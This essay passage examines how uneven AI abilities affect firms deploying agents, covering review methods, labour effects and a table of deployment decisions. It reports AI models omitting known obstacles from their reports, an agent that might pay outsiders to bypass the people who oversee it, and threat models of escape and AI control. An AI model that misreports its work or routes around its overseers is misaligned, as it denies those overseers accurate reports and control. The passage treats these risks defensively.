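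The best solution so far is to ask for evidence that is easier to check than the work, as mathematicians did. They had to check what the theorem said, but software checked the proof. Similarly, a manager can have an agent link every figure in a report to its source, or include a few tasks whose answers the manager already knows. Using a model from another company as a reviewer may catch errors that a copy of the same model would miss. These methods don't help much with a ten-year strategy, because there is little to check until the years have passed. A person may be able to judge only whether the reasoning is plausible, which is a weak test because fluent models are very good at producing plausible reasoning.

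Morris and colleagues suggest that a model could warn users about its own weak areas, or pass a task to a model better suited to it. This would be useful, but it depends on the model's tendency to report problems, which declined in GPT-6.2.

### Adapt to the gaps or prepare for replacement?

Toner draws three conclusions about what follows if AI stays uneven, though she calls this the most tentative part of her argument. Teams of people and AI may remain valuable for a long time, so it is worth studying how they should share work and when they should rely on each other. Organisations that can change their processes will gain an advantage, and many of them will be new firms without old habits. Anyone who hopes to use AI for safety research or for defence against cyberattacks and engineered diseases should push those uses now.

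She bases the last point on timing. If all of AI's abilities rose together, defenders could wait for better models, because help would arrive at the same time as the danger. If abilities arrive at different times, the dangerous ones may come first, and early effort could change that order.

Toner also wants people who understand AI's progress to argue more with people who have spent years doing difficult practical work. A firm can do this cheaply by having an engineer who knows what the latest agent can do talk with an administrator who knows why the purchasing system keeps rejecting orders.

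People who expect the gaps to close soon would give different advice. The November forecasts by Patel and Lifland and colleagues put about a year at most between AI that takes over research and AI that leads in every field. If those forecasts are right, a firm should spend little on organizing staff around AI's weak spots and should plan for when an agent can do the whole job, including what will happen to the staff.

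Whether to redesign a process around a gap in an agent's abilities depends on how long the gap will last. Suppose the redesign takes 600 hours of work and then saves 50 hours a month, so it breaks even after a year. If the gap closes after six months, the firm has lost 300 hours, and if it lasts three years, the firm has gained 1,200. A change that takes 50 hours and saves 10 a month breaks even in five months, so it is a good idea on almost any forecast.

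Toner doubts that drop-in workers will arrive before AI has transformed everything else in other ways. That is a fair objection to waiting for them. A firm that did nothing until 2028 would miss about a year of savings and would then have to hand whole jobs to agents without ever having managed one.

### Is an uneven system safer?

Morris and colleagues argue that uneven abilities could make an AI system either safer or more dangerous. A very uneven system may be a specialist that needs people to cover its gaps because it can't carry out a long plan across many fields, which would make it less likely to escape human control. But a system with extraordinary skill in one area and no common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend.

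A system that depends on people doesn't necessarily depend on the people who oversee it. Claudius tried to hire a security officer for its shop. An agent with money and an email account could pay a stranger to help with a step it can't do, or use another company's model. The gap would then slow the agent down without putting anyone responsible in charge. Limits on what the agent may spend and whom it may contact would protect the firm better than the gap does.

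The Golem Problem describes the agents of 2026 fairly well. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale, for cybersecurity skill. In some tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave a known obstacle out of its report. But its low rate of cheating shows that judgement can improve along with capability.

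Closing the gaps would reduce some accidents but make a deliberate escape easier, because an escape would require planning, technical skill and an understanding of people all at once. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend tracking a system's weakest abilities as well as its strongest, since improvement in the weakest may be the earlier warning. Toner adds that lasting gaps would give more time to AI control, a research field that assumes a model may be untrustworthy and uses other systems to restrict and monitor it.

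### Gradual help or sudden replacement

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that AI with uneven abilities will complement workers, while AI with more even abilities will replace them suddenly once it is cheaper than they are.

The price of AI can fall fast. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, and the two models came out less than three months apart. If an agent could do an entire job for $70 an hour and a person cost $40, no employer would switch. A sevenfold price cut would bring the agent down to $10, and nearly every employer would consider it. If a person still had to do a fifth of the work, the same price cut would save money, but the employer would still need that person.

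However, gaps in AI's abilities don't protect every worker. Morris and colleagues point out that a system could take over particular occupations well before it counts as AGI, provided it is competent across the board and its strengths match what those jobs need. If a person still does a fifth of the work in each of ten identical jobs, the firm needs only two people, unless cheaper work brings in more customers. Those two may be better paid, but the other eight would lose their jobs.

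### What a deployer should do

Permissions would still be necessary if the first AGI surpassed people at every task, because it could misunderstand what its user wanted and could do more harm than a less capable system with the same access. Which forecast is right matters much more for deciding where to spend money and how to prepare staff.

| Decision | If the gaps last | If the gaps close soon | Sensible either way |
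|---|---|---|---|
| Organising work | Rebuild processes around what AI does well and badly | Make only changes that pay off within months | Write down procedures that exist only in people's heads |
| Staff | Train people to find and cover weak spots | Plan early for retraining, redundancies and new roles | Keep some people who can do the work without AI |
| Permissions | Keep people in charge of tasks AI does badly | Review access at every new release | Cap spending, and require approval for anything hard to undo |
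| Review | Give experts the parts where AI fails | Build checks that don't rely on the reviewer being more skilled | Sample real work, and ask for a list of obstacles |
| Buying | Invest in tools designed for teams of people and AI | Sign short contracts | Test each new model on the firm's own tasks |

Most of the measures in the last column cost little. The exception is keeping people who can work without AI. They are also best able to tell when an agent's report is wrong. Keeping them looks wasteful while the agents perform well, but a firm that lets them go may not be able to replace them quickly.
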